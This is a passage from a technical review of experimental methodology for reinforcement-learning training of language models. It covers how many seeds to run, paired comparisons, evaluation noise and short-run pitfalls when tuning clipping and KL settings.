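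### How many seeds are enough?

Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs per setting needed to detect a gap of Δ points:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. With Verma's σ of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes 16 runs per setting, a 3-point gap 44, and a 2-point gap 99.

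Other set-ups are much less noisy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and no more than about 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The same formula then gives very different answers:

| Standard deviation between seeds | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap |
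|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 2.7 | 5 | 29 | 115 |
| 5 | 16 | 99 | 393 |

(Runs per setting. The minimum is set at three because fewer runs give almost no information about the spread. The formula is somewhat optimistic when n is small.)

A team therefore needs to measure its own σ by repeating the default run before planning the rest of the sweep. Reducing σ also reduces the number of runs needed. Verma found that a version with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about seven. This is less attractive for a clipping sweep, because changing the precision can change the ratios that ε limits.

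Using the same seeds for both settings can cancel out some of the luck they share, such as a favourable order of training problems. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO on three shared seeds. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new method's gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the runs had been independent but had the same spread, the standard deviation of the gains would have been about 0.76.

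Pairing does not always help this much. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports gains over DAPO of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on shared seeds. The standard deviation of these gains was 0.61, slightly more than the 0.47 expected from independent runs. The gains were still large enough that a t-test gives p = 0.012 and a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65 points.

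That p-value assumes that the gains follow a normal distribution, and three numbers are too few to check this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains models on random rewards, avoids the assumption by using a permutation test. The test tries every combination of signs for the paired differences and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the observed one. Three pairs give only eight combinations, so the p-value cannot go below 0.25. With six pairs, it can be as low as 0.03. Some of the paper's comparisons use 32 seeds.

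Many studies use far fewer seeds. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) used one per configuration because of the cost, and *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) gives cost as the reason that studies in this area rarely report error bars.

### Noise from the test itself

The same trained model gets different scores when it answers the same questions again. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in single-answer accuracy, with the most variation on small tests. On the 30-question AIME, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

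This kind of noise is easy to reduce by averaging several answers per problem. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score from one answer per problem has a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. Averaging 32 answers per problem cuts that to 1.5. Averaging doesn't remove the error from the choice of problems, because a model may happen to suit those particular 30. *SD-Search* (2026) trained search models with five seeds and found standard deviations of 2.2 to 2.8 points on a 125-question test but only 0.6 to 1.0 on tests with more than 3,000 questions.

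More test questions cannot make up for too few training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out that 200 questions are not 200 independent training seeds. Adding questions makes the score of a single run more precise, but that run may still have been lucky.

The evaluation procedure has to stay fixed too. Verma scored the same checkpoint twice with 500 questions per dataset and got overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. Both evaluations ranked this checkpoint first, so the choice of checkpoint did not change, but comparing one setting's score from the first evaluation with another's from the second would have been meaningless.

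### When short runs pick the wrong setting

A setting that learns quickly can have a lower performance ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' clearest example concerns batch size. Moving from batches of 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also delayed the halfway point from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900. If both start from a pass rate of 0.30, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the fitted curves give these scores:

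| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A comparison that stopped at 4,000 would favour the smaller batch by 17 points, and more seeds would only increase confidence in the wrong choice for a long run. The same mistake is possible with DAPO's upper clipping limit, because it also changes the ceiling. The smaller batch is still the better choice for a team with only 16,000 GPU-hours.

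Early gaps between runs can also disappear with more training. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), scores on a programming test ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 after one pass through the training data, depending on the reward and the data mixture. The researchers attribute most of this range to how quickly each model learned the required answer format. By the fifth pass, maths and code scores were similar across most runs.

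A fitted curve is useful only if it has the right shape. On Khatri and colleagues' longest run, a power law fitted to the first half predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the scores levelled off near 0.65. Fitting the first half of each finalist's run and checking the prediction against the second half can catch this error. If the prediction is wrong, the estimated ceiling is not a sound basis for choosing ε.

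### Small models, maths problems and default baselines

Much of the evidence on ε and β comes from Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained on maths. Park and colleagues tested a grid of 15 clipping settings on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using school-level word problems. Lian compared KL coefficients after training on a single arithmetic puzzle. Small models make repeated runs practical. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with five seeds on one consumer graphics card, and most runs took 16 to 24 hours. But running more seeds does not test whether a result holds for a larger model or another model family.

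Relying on Qwen is particularly risky because training with random rewards has raised its maths scores but done little for Llama and OLMo. A gain on Qwen may therefore come less from the new setting than from abilities that almost any training brings out. Repeating the final comparison on another model family would test this directly, and a run with random rewards can show how much scores improve without a useful signal.

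Baselines need the same care. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) varied PPO's ε from 0.01 to 100 on a simulated control task before using it as a baseline, and found no value clearly better than the default of 0.2. This is weak evidence about language models, but researchers who propose a replacement for clipping could run the same check on GRPO instead of leaving its clipping range at the default.
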